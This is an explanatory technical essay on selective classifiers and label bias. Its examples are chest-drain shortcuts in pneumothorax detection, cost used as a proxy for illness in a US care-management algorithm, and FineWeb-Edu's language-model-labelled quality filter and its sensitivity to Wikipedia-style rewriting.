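*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares a model with an ideal version that gives the same answers but withholds all the wrong ones before any right ones. If the model is correct on a fraction *a* of all cases, the ideal version is 100% accurate at any coverage up to *a*. At a higher coverage *c*, its accuracy is *a*/*c*. The model in the two-group example is correct on 79% of all cases. At the threshold of 1, it answers 51% of them with 90% accuracy. The ideal accuracy at that coverage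 is 100%, so the gap is 10 points.

Five sources of error together limit how large the gap can be. Some cases are ambiguous even to the best possible classifier, the model may be too simple, its confidence values may rank cases in the wrong order, the data are finite, and training may be imperfect or the new cases may differ from the old. Each calls for a different remedy, such as repeated labels for ambiguous cases or a larger model when the current one is too simple.

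Ordinary recalibration doesn't correct a bad ranking of cases. In Rabanser and Papernot's experiments, temperature scaling, a standard recalibration method, made the confidence values more accurate but didn't improve the ranking. The methods that improved it used more information about each case or combined several models.

Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, start from a classical theorem by Neyman and Pearson. It implies that the best confidence score divides how typical a case is of those the model gets right by how typical it is of those the model gets wrong. One of their methods estimates this ratio by comparing a new case's distance from the nearest correctly classified training examples with its distance from the nearest misclassified ones. Their methods beat existing confidence scores on a range of image and language tasks, including tests where the new inputs differed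 from the training data.

This could help with the smaller group in the example. If the model had misclassified many untreated patients in training, it would give similar new patients low confidence scores and pass them to a doctor. But Heng and Soh's main tests don't involve drains or other medical groups. The method also needs enough misclassified training examples to learn from, and a network that has memorised its training labels may have few.

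### Correcting the scores group by group

Kina and Petersen changed the ranking by recalibrating scores separately for patients with and without drains. They argue that a model trained in the ordinary way matches its scores to how common the disease is in each group, so a drain raises a patient's score even when the lungs look the same. Their correction adjusts the scores as if half the patients in each group were ill. For a score r from a group where a share π of patients are ill, it multiplies the odds r/(1 − r) by (1 − π)/π.

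Suppose 75% of the patients with drains in the training data have a collapsed lung, compared with 25% of those without drains. The correction divides the odds by three for the first group and multiplies them by three for the second. A patient with a drain who scored 0.60 now scores 0.33, and a patient without one who scored 0.40 now scores 0.67. The order within each group stays the same, but the patient without a drain now ranks above the patient with one, a change that no single threshold on the original scores could make.

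Separate recalibration, fitted from data instead of from this formula, raised the CheXpert network's area under the curve from 0.23 to 0.73 on the second test. The network had therefore learned something about the disease itself, although this was not apparent from its final scores. On the first test, the area under the curve fell from 0.995 to 0.73 because the drain no longer helped identify the disease.

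That fall is the main argument against the method. In a hospital where most patients with collapsed lungs have drains, a model that doesn't use them will look worse on average. But the hospital gains little from finding patients it is already treating. A more practical worry is that the CheXpert test used only 100 images, though Kina and Petersen repeated the training ten times. Separate recalibration also gave the best result on a second X-ray dataset.

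*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* prompted a related proposal, *Fair Selective Classification Via Sufficiency*, which proves that abstaining improves performance in every group if the scores satisfy a condition called sufficiency. Roughly, this means that a given score corresponds to the same chance of disease in each group. Which groups are used matters, though, because scores could satisfy the condition for everyone without a drain while the model still misses most of the few patients in that group who have a collapsed lung.

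### Retraining and different data

Developers can also retrain the model to rely less on the drain. Jones and colleagues used a method that focuses training on whichever group currently has the highest loss. The retrained models had similar accuracy across groups when they answered every case, and as they refused more cases, their accuracy on the rest rose in every group. This fits the theorem, which predicts gains wherever the model starts out right more than half the time.

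Kina and Petersen tried a different penalty, which applies when patients with the same diagnosis get different average scores depending on whether they have a drain. Training with this penalty clearly outperformed the other methods they tested on the full CheXpert network. It also has a practical advantage over separate recalibration, because it requires drain labels only for training, not for new patients.

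An option that takes fewer resources is to keep the network and retrain only its last layer on a small set with equal numbers from each group. Kina and Petersen summarised each method by the harmonic mean of its results on the two kinds of test. Ordinary training scored 0.37, retraining the last layer 0.56, and separate recalibration without retraining 0.73.

*Deep Learning-based Diagnosis and Localization of Pneumothorax on Portable Supine Chest X-ray* instead removed the shortcut from the data by excluding every image with a drain. People also marked where the pneumothorax was. Both of the paper's systems had an area under the curve above 0.94. The images and labels differ from those in ChestX-ray14, so the comparison with 0.77 is loose, but the result shows a model can detect collapsed lungs well without seeing a drain.

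### Finding out who has a drain

Most of these methods need to know which patients have drains, but the large datasets didn't include that information. Researchers usually train a second classifier to supply it, which can introduce new label errors. In *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026), a drain detector with a threshold of 0.05 found every drain in its test set and classified 97.1% of the images correctly. Its developers set the threshold low because their priority was to avoid missing drains.

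The detector's training and test images came from NEATX, a set of drain annotations made by non-experts. According to Pedersen and colleagues, NEATX covers only patients with pneumothorax, so its test images can't be used to measure how well a detector works on patients without it. For those patients, they used labels from a similar detector. They checked five images themselves and found drains in three that the detector had marked as having none. Five images are too few to estimate an error rate, but errors of this kind would put patients in the wrong group, and recalibrating each group separately would then adjust those patients' scores in the wrong direction.

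Developers also have to know which feature to look for. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that the groups a model fails on often don't match the information hospitals record. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried to find such groups automatically by sorting the positive test images into clusters according to the network's internal features. Drains appeared in 17% of the images in the cluster where the network made more mistakes and 84% in the cluster where it made fewer. On the MURA images, the same method barely separated the groups, so a radiologist would still have had to look through the mistakes.

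## Selecting patients for extra care: medical cost as a label for illness

Many US hospitals choose patients for extra care with an algorithm trained to predict the cost of each patient's treatment, whereas the labels in the X-ray datasets were meant to record disease. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one such algorithm in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). Its cost predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients, but Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. By industry estimates, algorithms of this type scored about 200 million people a year in the United States.

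### The programme and its patients

High-risk care management programmes give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments with primary care doctors. Places are expensive, so hospitals want to give them to the patients who would benefit most. Benefit is hard to predict, because it depends on how the same patient would do with and without the programme. Hospitals therefore look for the patients with the greatest needs, assuming that they will benefit most.

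The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015, all of them insured. The algorithm used a patient's insurance claims from one year, including diagnoses, medications and costs, to predict the patient's total medical cost the following year. It did not use race. The hospital automatically selected patients for enrolment if they scored above the 97th percentile. If they scored above the 55th, the hospital sent information to their doctor, who considered whether the programme would help.

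Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores with need by counting each patient's active chronic conditions, such as diabetes and heart failure. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 4.8 conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and worse blood sugar control than White patients with the same score.

The paper then simulated enrolment without this gap by replacing White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

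### Why accurate cost predictions misjudged need

The algorithm was well calibrated for cost in both groups. Black patients with the median score went on to cost $5,147 a year, and White patients with that score cost $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients.

But spending depends on how much care patients get as well as how ill they are. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They had lower costs for specialists and inpatient surgery, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues did not test the causes, but they list several from earlier research. Even insured patients may lack transport, child care or time off work, and distrust of doctors or bias among doctors may also reduce the care Black patients get.

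Suppose treatment costs $3,000 a year per condition for patients with good access to care and $2,400 for patients with poor access. A predicted cost of $12,000 then means four conditions for a patient with good access and five for a patient with poor access. A more accurate cost model would not close this gap, because the prediction is already right for both patients. As with the bicycle sales, checking the records would not help.

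### One threshold, higher or lower

In the invented example below, the cost predictions are exactly right, but some patients get much less care for each condition than others.

| Patient | Group | Chronic conditions | Predicted cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | First | 5 | $15,000 |
| B | First | 3 | $12,000 |
| C | Second | 5 | $10,000 |
| D | First | 2 | $9,000 |
| E | Second | 3 | $7,800 |
| F | Second | 6 | $7,200 |
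| G | First | 4 | $6,000 |
| H | Second | 4 | $4,000 |

With a threshold of $9,000, the hospital gives four places to patients A to D, who have 15 conditions in total. F, the sickest of the eight, misses out, while D, who has only two conditions, gets a place. Raising the threshold to $12,000 leaves only A and B. Lowering it to $7,000 adds F, but the hospital then needs six places, because any threshold low enough to include F also includes D and E. If the hospital ranked patients by illness, it could give the four places to F, A, C and either G or H, for a total of 20 conditions.

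A low threshold can still be useful if someone then ranks the patients above it more accurately. The hospital's referral threshold, at the 55th percentile, gave doctors a chance to do this. The programme enrolled 1.3% of the sample, and 19.2% of those enrolled were Black. If the same number of patients had been chosen at random within each percentile of the score, 18.3% would have been Black. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias, but the test they report (P = 0.83) gives no evidence that the difference was more than chance.

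They also simulated the hospital choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions within each percentile. Black patients would have made up 26.9% of those enrolled, and the programme would have covered 6.4% of all active chronic conditions in the sample instead of 3.3%. Choosing by predicted illness alone would have raised these figures to 29.2% and 7.6%. Adding a second ranking by illness would therefore have achieved most of the improvement that came from dropping the cost score entirely.

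### Separate thresholds for each group

Another option is to give each group its own threshold. In the example, a single threshold gave three of the four places to the first group. Thresholds of $12,000 for the first group and $7,800 for the second would give each group two places. E would replace D, and the number of conditions covered would rise from 15 to 16.

This equalises enrolment but, like the separate recalibration for patients with and without chest drains, leaves the order within each group unchanged. F still ranks below E despite having twice as many conditions, and G still ranks below B and D. The best pair of thresholds for four places would enrol A, C, E and F, who have 19 conditions in total. But the hospital would need data on illness to find that pair, and with those data it could train a model to predict illness instead.

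A hospital could also choose the thresholds so that the last patients enrolled from each group are equally ill. The simulation by Obermeyer and colleagues did roughly this, and Black patients made up 46.5% of those selected. The original threshold selected about 4.5% of Black patient-years and 2.8% of White ones (a patient-year is one patient's data for one year). Reaching the simulated share would mean selecting about 12% of Black patient-years and 2% of White ones. When the researchers later trained a model on illness, Black patients made up 26.7% of its top 3%. The 46.5% share therefore reflects how far apart the thresholds on a cost score would have to be, and is a poor forecast of the share a better label would produce.

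Modenesi, Chen and colleagues provide evidence in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) that the real score also misjudges patients within each group. They used synthetic records that Obermeyer and colleagues released in place of the confidential originals. They converted the commercial score into a predicted number of chronic conditions, using a curve that never reverses the order of two patients. They then sorted the patients into sets with similar features, giving most weight to the features that predict illness.

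The converted score predicted an average of 1.35 conditions, almost exactly the 1.36 observed. But it was 0.78 conditions too low for patients with hypertension and many earlier conditions, who made up a third of the total, and between 0.19 and 0.72 too high for the four healthier sets of patients. In the hypertension set, the score was too low for both Black and White patients, but the shortfall was 0.61 conditions larger for Black patients. Separate thresholds by race could offset this racial difference, but they would not move patients in the hypertension set ahead of healthier patients of the same race.

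There are also legal objections. In 2024, the US Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in federally funded health programmes. The rule's ban on discrimination through patient care decision support tools was due to take effect in May 2025, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools* (2025). Manatt's *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI* explains that hospitals must make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race as an input. The National Law Review reports that the department's civil rights office also warned against adjusting an algorithm's output by race, because this may create or contribute to discrimination.

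Separate thresholds for each race do not change the score, but two patients with the same score could get different decisions because of their race. A hospital would therefore probably face the same objection. The commercial algorithm did not use race, so a search for tools that use race as an input would have missed it.

The first practical problem is choosing the groups. Modenesi and colleagues trained their own model on cost and found that it overestimated women's chronic conditions by 0.73 more than men's. Thresholds set only by race would not close that gap. They would also make it harder for a White patient with poor access to care to get a place, although that patient's cost understates their illness too. In their 2025 review, *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, Coots, Linn and colleagues warn that popular methods for making health algorithms fairer can worsen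 outcomes for patients of every racial and ethnic group. They recommend judging algorithms by their effects on patients and stating the trade-offs openly.

### Training on a different label

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way, without using race, on two thirds of their data. One predicted total cost, one predicted avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted the number of active chronic conditions. For the remaining third of the data, the table shows what share of each outcome came from the 3% of patients with the highest scores.

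| Training label | Share of total cost | Share of avoidable cost | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The patients selected by the model trained on chronic conditions accounted for about 40% more chronic illness than those selected by the model trained on total cost, and nearly twice as many of them were Black. They accounted for less of the total cost but almost as much of the avoidable cost. Avoidable cost matters more here because these programmes work mainly by preventing medical crises, and they increase some other costs, such as primary care. Even a hospital that only wanted to save money would have little reason to prefer the total-cost label to the illness label, and it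 would do best with avoidable cost as the label.

After finishing their analysis, Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the algorithm's manufacturer, which repeated it on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the same type of model and inputs but replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84%.

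This is strong evidence that changing the label can remove most of the measured gap without a new fitting method. It comes from a test on existing records, though, and doesn't show what happened to patients. The measure of success also closely resembled part of the new label, so some improvement was to be expected.

Modenesi and colleagues found a similar effect in the synthetic records. They trained two models that differed only in their labels, one on cost and one on the number of chronic conditions. The illness label shrank the gap between the errors for Black and White patients by 0.47 conditions, to 0.13. The illness model's predictions had no detectable error in any of the sets of patients. The agreement is reassuring but not independent confirmation, because the synthetic records imitate the original ones.

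A hospital may want to compare labels before it collects a full dataset. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) describes a method called AEquity, which looks for biased labels by measuring how readily a model can learn from each group's data. The paper reports that, in a test on the same three labels, 1,024 records balanced by race (about 3% of the available data) were enough to identify the label that minimised the bias. Such a method can help a hospital choose among the labels it already has, but the best of them may still be a poor measure of need.

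### Using fewer inputs when cost is the only label

If a hospital has only cost labels, it may be able to improve the ranking by removing some of the model's inputs. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, worked out when this helps. Suppose a model predicts cost from a patient's current health, and its makers consider adding past spending. Among patients with the same recorded health, let V be the average variance that past spending adds to the predictions, and let C be the average covariance between the new predictions and true need. If cost and need are on the same scale, adding past spending changes the mean squared error in predicting need by

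V − 2C.

The extra input reduces the error only if C is more than half of V. If past spending mostly reflects access to care, C may be close to zero or negative. In that case, the extra input makes the model better at predicting cost but worse at predicting need.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested this on the synthetic records. They trained two models to predict future cost, one on all 150 available inputs and the other on the 128 that remained after removing past costs, age, sex and race. At every programme size they tested, the model with fewer inputs selected more patients who would have at least three chronic conditions in the following year, and more Black patients.

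The experiment removed spending and demographic information together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. The commercial algorithm already excluded race, so removing past costs from it might help less than this comparison suggests. Still, the experiment shows that changing the inputs can improve the ranking even when the label stays the same.

### Illness records are unequal too

The number of chronic conditions also comes from medical records, and doctors can record only the illnesses they find. Black patients in the hospital study were sicker than White patients but averaged fewer outpatient visits a year (4.31 compared with 4.94). *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) notes that poor care leads to underdiagnosis in medical data. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* (2026) states that a recorded diagnosis can reflect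 a clinician's judgement or a shortage of resources instead of standard criteria.

Suppose two patients each have five chronic conditions, but doctors have diagnosed all five in the first patient and only three in the second. A model trained on diagnoses would learn to give patients like the second lower scores. If underdiagnosis was more common among Black patients in the hospital study, the true difference in illness at equal scores was larger than the recorded difference of 4.8 against 3.8 conditions, and some of the bias would remain after retraining on the illness label. Modenesi and colleagues acknowledge that their own audit has this limit, because comparing predictions with a recorded outcome cannot reveal bias in the record.

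Heavy use of medical care can also look like a risk factor. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* cites a model in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury predicted stroke. None of the three has a medical connection with stroke, but patients who use a lot of care are more likely to have them on record.

Laboratory tests and physical measurements offer a partial check because they depend less on a doctor's judgement. The differences in blood pressure and blood sugar make it unlikely that the gap Obermeyer and colleagues found came only from how doctors recorded diagnoses. But hospitals have test results only for patients who were tested, and some instruments are less accurate for some groups. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, have given systematically biased readings across racial groups.

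*RISED* (2026), a framework for testing medical algorithms before hospitals use them, sets three conditions for a measure of need. It must not derive from the training label or the features used to construct that label, it must come from outside the data fed to the model, and clinicians must be able to defend it as a measure of need. The framework warns against measures of how much care patients use, since these can reflect the same barriers to access that the test is meant to find. If two measures of need lead to different conclusions about a model, its makers should obtain an independent measure.

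A model trained on diagnoses should be tested against something other than diagnoses. A hospital could invite a random sample of patients, including people who rarely see a doctor, for a full examination and compare the results with the model's scores. This would check the label as well as the model, though patients with poor access to care might also be the least likely to attend.

The hospital originally wanted to enrol the patients who would benefit most, and it used need as a proxy for benefit. Even a perfect record of illness would not show who should get a place, because someone with seven severe conditions might gain less from extra appointments than someone with three that are just getting out of control. To find out who benefits most, the hospital would have to compare similar patients with and without the programme, for example by assigning some places at random.

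## Selecting educational web pages: labels written by a language model

Hospitals trained their algorithm on cost because they already had billing records. No such records exist for how educational a web page is, so a language model wrote the labels for FineWeb-Edu, the collection that Rathi and Radford filtered for medicine. Language models trained on the selected pages do better on tests of knowledge than models trained on unselected ones. But rewriting a page in the style of Wikipedia tends to raise its score, even when the rewriter is told not to change the content.

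### From a language model's scores to a filter

In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) describe building FineWeb, a collection of about 15 trillion tokens from a public archive of the web. To find its educational pages, they sampled 460,000 pages and had Meta's Llama-3-70B score each from 0 to 5.

Penedo and colleagues prompted Llama to score how useful a page would be for teaching at school level, using five criteria worth one point each. A page earns its first point for some basic information on an educational topic, even if adverts surround it. The third point requires coherent text that introduces key concepts from school curricula, and the fourth requires a clear and consistent writing style. They specified school level because they didn't want Llama to favour highly technical pages, such as research paper abstracts.

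They then trained a much smaller model to copy Llama's scores. An existing network turns each page into a list of numbers, and a linear formula fitted to 410,000 of the labelled pages turns those numbers into a score. Scoring all of FineWeb took 6,000 H100 GPU hours. They rounded the scores to whole numbers and kept the pages at 3 or above, so a raw score just over 2.5 was enough to pass. This removed 92% of the data and left 1.3 trillion tokens.

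### How well the small model copies the labels

The model card, Hugging Face's *FineWeb-Edu classifier*, compares the two sets of scores on 46,867 pages held out from training. After rounding, the scores agree on 71% of pages. The card also gives the number of pages for each pair of scores, so we can calculate the effect of each threshold. The table treats the 4,339 pages that Llama scored 3 or higher as the pages to find.

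| Threshold | Pages kept | Precision | Recall | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14,657 | 29% | 98% | 10,460 |
| 3 | 3,513 | 76% | 62% | 2,494 |
| 4 | 488 | 98% | 11% | 3,867 |

Both the card and the paper report an F1 of 82% at a threshold of 3, but a precision of 76% and a recall of 62% give an F1 of 68% for educational pages. The higher figure is probably an average over both classes, because F1 for the rejected pages is 97% and the mean of 68% and 97% is about 83%. More than nine in ten pages are in the rejected class, and most of those are easy to reject, so the average makes the filter look better at finding educational pages than it is.

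Most of the classifier's mistakes are near misses. Of the 834 pages it kept that Llama's labels would have excluded, 764 were labelled 2 and none were labelled 0. Precision rises steeply with the threshold, as expected when the scores rank cases well.

Llama also produced the held-out labels, so this comparison can't show whether Llama overrates pages that look like textbooks. According to the model card, the higher scores may overfit to "academic looking content".

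### Choosing the threshold by benchmark

A threshold of 3 gives the fewest errors in the table, but Penedo and colleagues chose it for its benchmark results. They trained language models that differed only in the threshold used to select their training pages, and a threshold of 3 gave the best average score across a set of benchmarks.

According to Hugging Face's online account of the project, thresholds above 3 improved results on tests of knowledge and reasoning but significantly worsened them on HellaSwag and PIQA, two tests of everyday common sense. The best threshold therefore depends on which tests go into the average. The comparison also used small training runs, with 8 billion tokens per model according to the online account and 28 billion according to the paper.

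A longer run, on 350 billion tokens, compared the chosen threshold with no educational filter. With the filter, scores rose from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, which consists of school science questions. The HellaSwag score fell slightly. A threshold of 2 had also done well in the smaller comparison, so Hugging Face released a second dataset of 5.4 trillion tokens selected with that threshold.

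The threshold of 3 doesn't carry over to similar filters. Gold, Schwirjow and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Device*, built a German version with another language model as the labeller and trained a model on 20 billion tokens at each threshold. A threshold of 1 was no better than 0, 2 was clearly better, and 3 brought no further gain. They kept the pages scoring 2 or above, since a higher threshold would have discarded more text without improving the results.

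### The same page in Wikipedia style

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested whether presentation alone could change a page's score. They sampled 100,000 pages from FineWeb and had a language model, Qwen 2.5 72B, rewrite each one as a Wikipedia article. They told the model to keep every fact, name and date, add nothing new, and stay within 10% of the original length. They then scored both versions with the FineWeb-Edu classifier and with two classifiers from NVIDIA's NemoCurator, which use the same underlying network but were trained on labels from other language models.

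| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Rejected pages that reach 3 when rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | over 7% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The last column comes from the body of the paper. The abstract has a different figure for FineWeb-Edu, with the filter reversing its decision for about 7% of the documents. The gap isn't explained by the different totals behind the two figures. The body counts only pages that originally scored 2 or lower, and if these are about 92% of all pages, 6% of them is only 5.5% of the total. The figure in the abstract may be the Mixtral one, used by mistake.

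Even 6% is a lot for a filter that keeps so few pages. If about 8 pages in 100 pass as they are, rewriting all 100 would let in another 5 or 6.

In one of the paper's examples, a review of a cup of tea with chocolate chips in it scored 0.52. The rewritten version, which begins with a heading about the preparation of "a Notable Cup of Tea" and calls the reviewer "a user", scored 2.76. With Hugging Face's rounding, that page would enter FineWeb-Edu. Rewriting a post that invited readers to reply with a haiku raised its score from −0.04 to 1.79, which is still below the threshold.

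Raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem. At a threshold of 4, the FineWeb-Edu classifier still passed about 1% of the rewritten pages. That is far fewer than at 3, but the stricter threshold also removes ordinary pages by a similar proportion, cutting the share of the model card's held-out pages that pass from 7.5% to 1%. The comparison is rough, because the samples differ and the paper doesn't make clear whether its 1% includes pages that scored 4 before rewriting. Still, these figures don't suggest that rewritten pages make up a smaller share of pages at the top of the scale than of pages just above 3.

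### Is a higher score for better style a mistake?

Some of the rise follows from the criteria in Llama's prompt, which give points for coherence and clear writing. Tidying a disorganised page may also make it easier to learn from. These reasons justify the rise less well for the tea review, which teaches nothing on a school curriculum in either version.

The rewriting also changed content as well as style. In another example, it added a closing sentence to a classroom exercise on binary code, recommending the exercise to educators. The score barely moved, from 4.17 to 4.15. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz acknowledge that some outputs are noisy and that their figures are approximate. Without a check of how often the content changed, we can't say how much of the average rise comes from presentation.

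Another reason for caution is that rewriting a page can make it better training text, in which case it would deserve a higher score. In the German project, Gold and colleagues took pages that had scored between 1.5 and 2, just below their threshold, and had a language model rewrite them as textbooks, children's textbooks or blog posts. A model trained only on the rewritten pages did as well as models trained on original pages that had scored 2 or 3.

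Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz's rewriting changed more than style, though. The new versions were shorter, and Gold and colleagues think they probably left out repetitive and non-educational material. The original pages were also already close to passing. Training one model on the originals and another on the rewritten versions would show whether the higher scores predict better training text in this case too.

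A page's score depends on its subject as well as its style. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz sorted pages into 26 subject areas and found that science scored among the highest, while rewriting raised the average in all 26. Penedo and colleagues' results also suggest that subject matters. They measured how well their models predicted different kinds of text, using perplexity (lower is better). Training on FineWeb-Edu instead of FineWeb lowered perplexity on Wikipedia articles about mathematics from 12.7 to 9.9 but raised it on those about the arts and entertainment from 13.7 to 19.0. All Wikipedia articles have roughly the same style, so a filter that selected only for that style would be unlikely to produce this split.

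### People give lower scores than the language model

To find out whether the labels were also at fault, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz gave the same scoring prompt to three master's students on a language processing course. All three scored every page in a set of 100. Their scores averaged 0.77 points below those of Llama 3.1 70B, a slightly newer model than the one that labelled the pages for FineWeb-Edu.

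Across the whole corpus, Llama could overrate pages by much less than 0.77 points on average. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz looked for pages whose classifier scores changed most when the pages were rewritten, and these may well be the pages on which Llama and people disagree most. They also chose the pages so that each of Llama's scores was equally common, which means a third of them have a 4 or a 5 from Llama, compared with 2% of the model card's held-out pages. People can't score a page below 0, so they have more room to go below a high score from Llama than a low one.

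The average also doesn't show whether Llama overrates all pages equally or mainly overrates polished ones. A higher threshold could correct a uniform error, but overrating mainly polished pages would put pages in the wrong order. To tell which is happening, the developers would need human scores for a random sample of pages, broken down by style and subject.

Relabelling could then improve the classifier. For instance, its makers might check that each rewritten page has the same content as the original, then add it to the training data with the original's label, so that style no longer predicts the label. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz didn't try this.

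### Ranking by a ratio of likelihoods

Instead of having a language model label pages, many developers start from a set of texts they consider good, such as textbooks or answers to questions. They train a classifier to tell these texts from ordinary web pages, score the whole web with it, and keep the highest-scoring pages. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2026), a study from Apple, examines what this procedure selects. The scores don't quite measure how similar a page is to the chosen set, though developers often assume they do.

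Suppose that the training data contain equal numbers of texts from the chosen set and from the web. A certain kind of text makes up a share p of the chosen set and a share q of the web. A flexible classifier's score approaches the share of positive labels, as with the newsletters in the spam example. Here the positive label means "from the chosen set", so the score is

p/(p + q) = r/(1 + r), where r = p/q.

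The score rises with r, the ratio of the two likelihoods, so a text can score highly either because it is common in the chosen set or because it is rare on the web. If the training data contained more web pages than chosen texts, all the scores would be lower but their order would stay the same.

| Kind of text | Share of the chosen set | Share of the web | Ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked exercises | 10% | 1% | 10 | 0.91 |
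| Explanatory articles | 60% | 20% | 3 | 0.75 |
| News reports | 25% | 25% | 1 | 0.50 |
| Adverts and the rest | 5% | 54% | 0.09 | 0.08 |

Explanatory articles are the most typical texts in the chosen set, but worked exercises score higher because the web has so few of them. A developer who keeps the top 21% of the web gets mostly explanatory articles, with a few exercises. Keeping only the top 1% leaves only exercises, which make up just a tenth of the chosen set. The stricter threshold therefore makes the selection less like the set it was meant to resemble.

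### Better benchmarks, worse prediction of the chosen set

Nait Saada and colleagues found this pattern in real data. They trained a classifier on each of five chosen sets and used each classifier to select portions of a large web collection, ranging from a small fraction to all of it. They then trained a 350-million-parameter language model on each selection, tested it on ARC-Easy, the easier of two sets of school science questions, and measured how well it predicted the texts in the chosen set.

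Accuracy on the questions generally rose as the selection became stricter. The exception was a set of mathematical web pages, where accuracy dipped at the strictest settings, perhaps because the selected pages were too specialised.

As selection became stricter, models predicted the chosen set better at first and then worse. For two of the sets, OpenOrca and KnowledgePile, the strictest selections produced models that predicted the chosen set less well than a model trained on the unfiltered web. Stricter selection kept improving both measures only when the chosen set was ARC-Easy itself.

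To explain this, they divided KnowledgePile into ten parts by classifier score. As they made the selection stricter, models became steadily better at predicting the top tenth and much worse at predicting the bottom tenth. In effect, the filter was also selecting within KnowledgePile, favouring the texts least like the ordinary web. Those texts seem to be more useful for the benchmark. Further training on the top tenth improved a larger model's results on ARC-Easy, while the same amount of training on the full set didn't.

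A comparison with importance sampling, which is meant to select web pages in the same proportions as the chosen set, supports the explanation. With OpenOrca as the chosen set, importance sampling produced models that predicted OpenOrca better but answered fewer questions correctly than the models trained on filtered text. Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that quality filtering works mainly by removing bad text. So much of the web is junk that being unlike most web pages is a useful sign of quality, even for a page that isn't typical of the chosen set.

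They also claim that filtered text can be better than the chosen set itself. Few chosen sets are large enough to train a model on, so they made a large one by keeping the 20% of web pages that scored highest against OpenOrca. A model trained directly on these pages reached an accuracy of 50.1%. They then trained another classifier using these pages as the chosen set, and kept the 1% of web pages that it scored highest. A model trained on that selection reached 53.8%.

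This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the "chosen set" was also filtered web text, not text that people had written or picked for its quality. The two selections also differed in strictness, and stricter selection usually raised accuracy by itself. Training a model on the original classifier's top 1% would show whether the second round of filtering added anything.

### Useful for training, but not a measure of quality

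A filter can improve a language model without measuring the quality it is named after. Nait Saada and colleagues found that the OpenOrca classifier used length as a shortcut. The texts in OpenOrca are shorter than most web pages, so the classifier gave shorter pages higher scores. Restricting OpenOrca by length didn't remove the effect, which disappeared only when they also matched the web pages in the training data for length.

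They also tested the scores against a definition of quality that doesn't depend on a chosen set. By this definition, collection A is better than collection B if a model trained on A predicts B better than a model trained on B does. This can happen only because training is imperfect. When they shuffled the words in some documents, collections with fewer shuffled documents mostly met the definition, but collections ranked by the OpenOrca classifier did not. Pages with middling scores were better by this definition than the top 5%, perhaps because they were more varied.

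That definition is arguably too demanding, since a good textbook needn't teach a model to predict adverts. But the scores also failed to track similarity to the chosen set, so the benchmark gains are the main remaining reason to use them.

The ratio account doesn't apply directly to FineWeb-Edu, because its classifier copies scores and never compares two collections, but the same distinction holds. The rise on ARC from 46% to 57% is good evidence that the selected pages are useful for training. A filter that mostly removed junk might produce a similar gain, so the rise isn't evidence that a page scored 3 is more educational than one scored 2.

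The same uncertainty arises in work on other languages. Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, trained a classifier on texts in four Nordic languages and used it to select French web pages. A language model trained on those pages did slightly better on average than one trained on pages chosen by a French classifier. Something in the scores transfers between languages, but the researchers say they can't tell whether it is meaning or regularities of format, such as Wikipedia's layout.

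In *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*, Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026) extended FineWeb-Edu's scores to more than 100 languages. They translated about 5 million pages into English, scored the translations with the FineWeb-Edu classifier, and trained a new classifier to predict those scores from the original pages. Keeping the top 10% of pages raised a small model's average across nine tests from 38.5% to 41.4%. The new classifier learned from the FineWeb-Edu classifier, which had itself learned from Llama's scores, so any bias towards a particular style could pass through each step.

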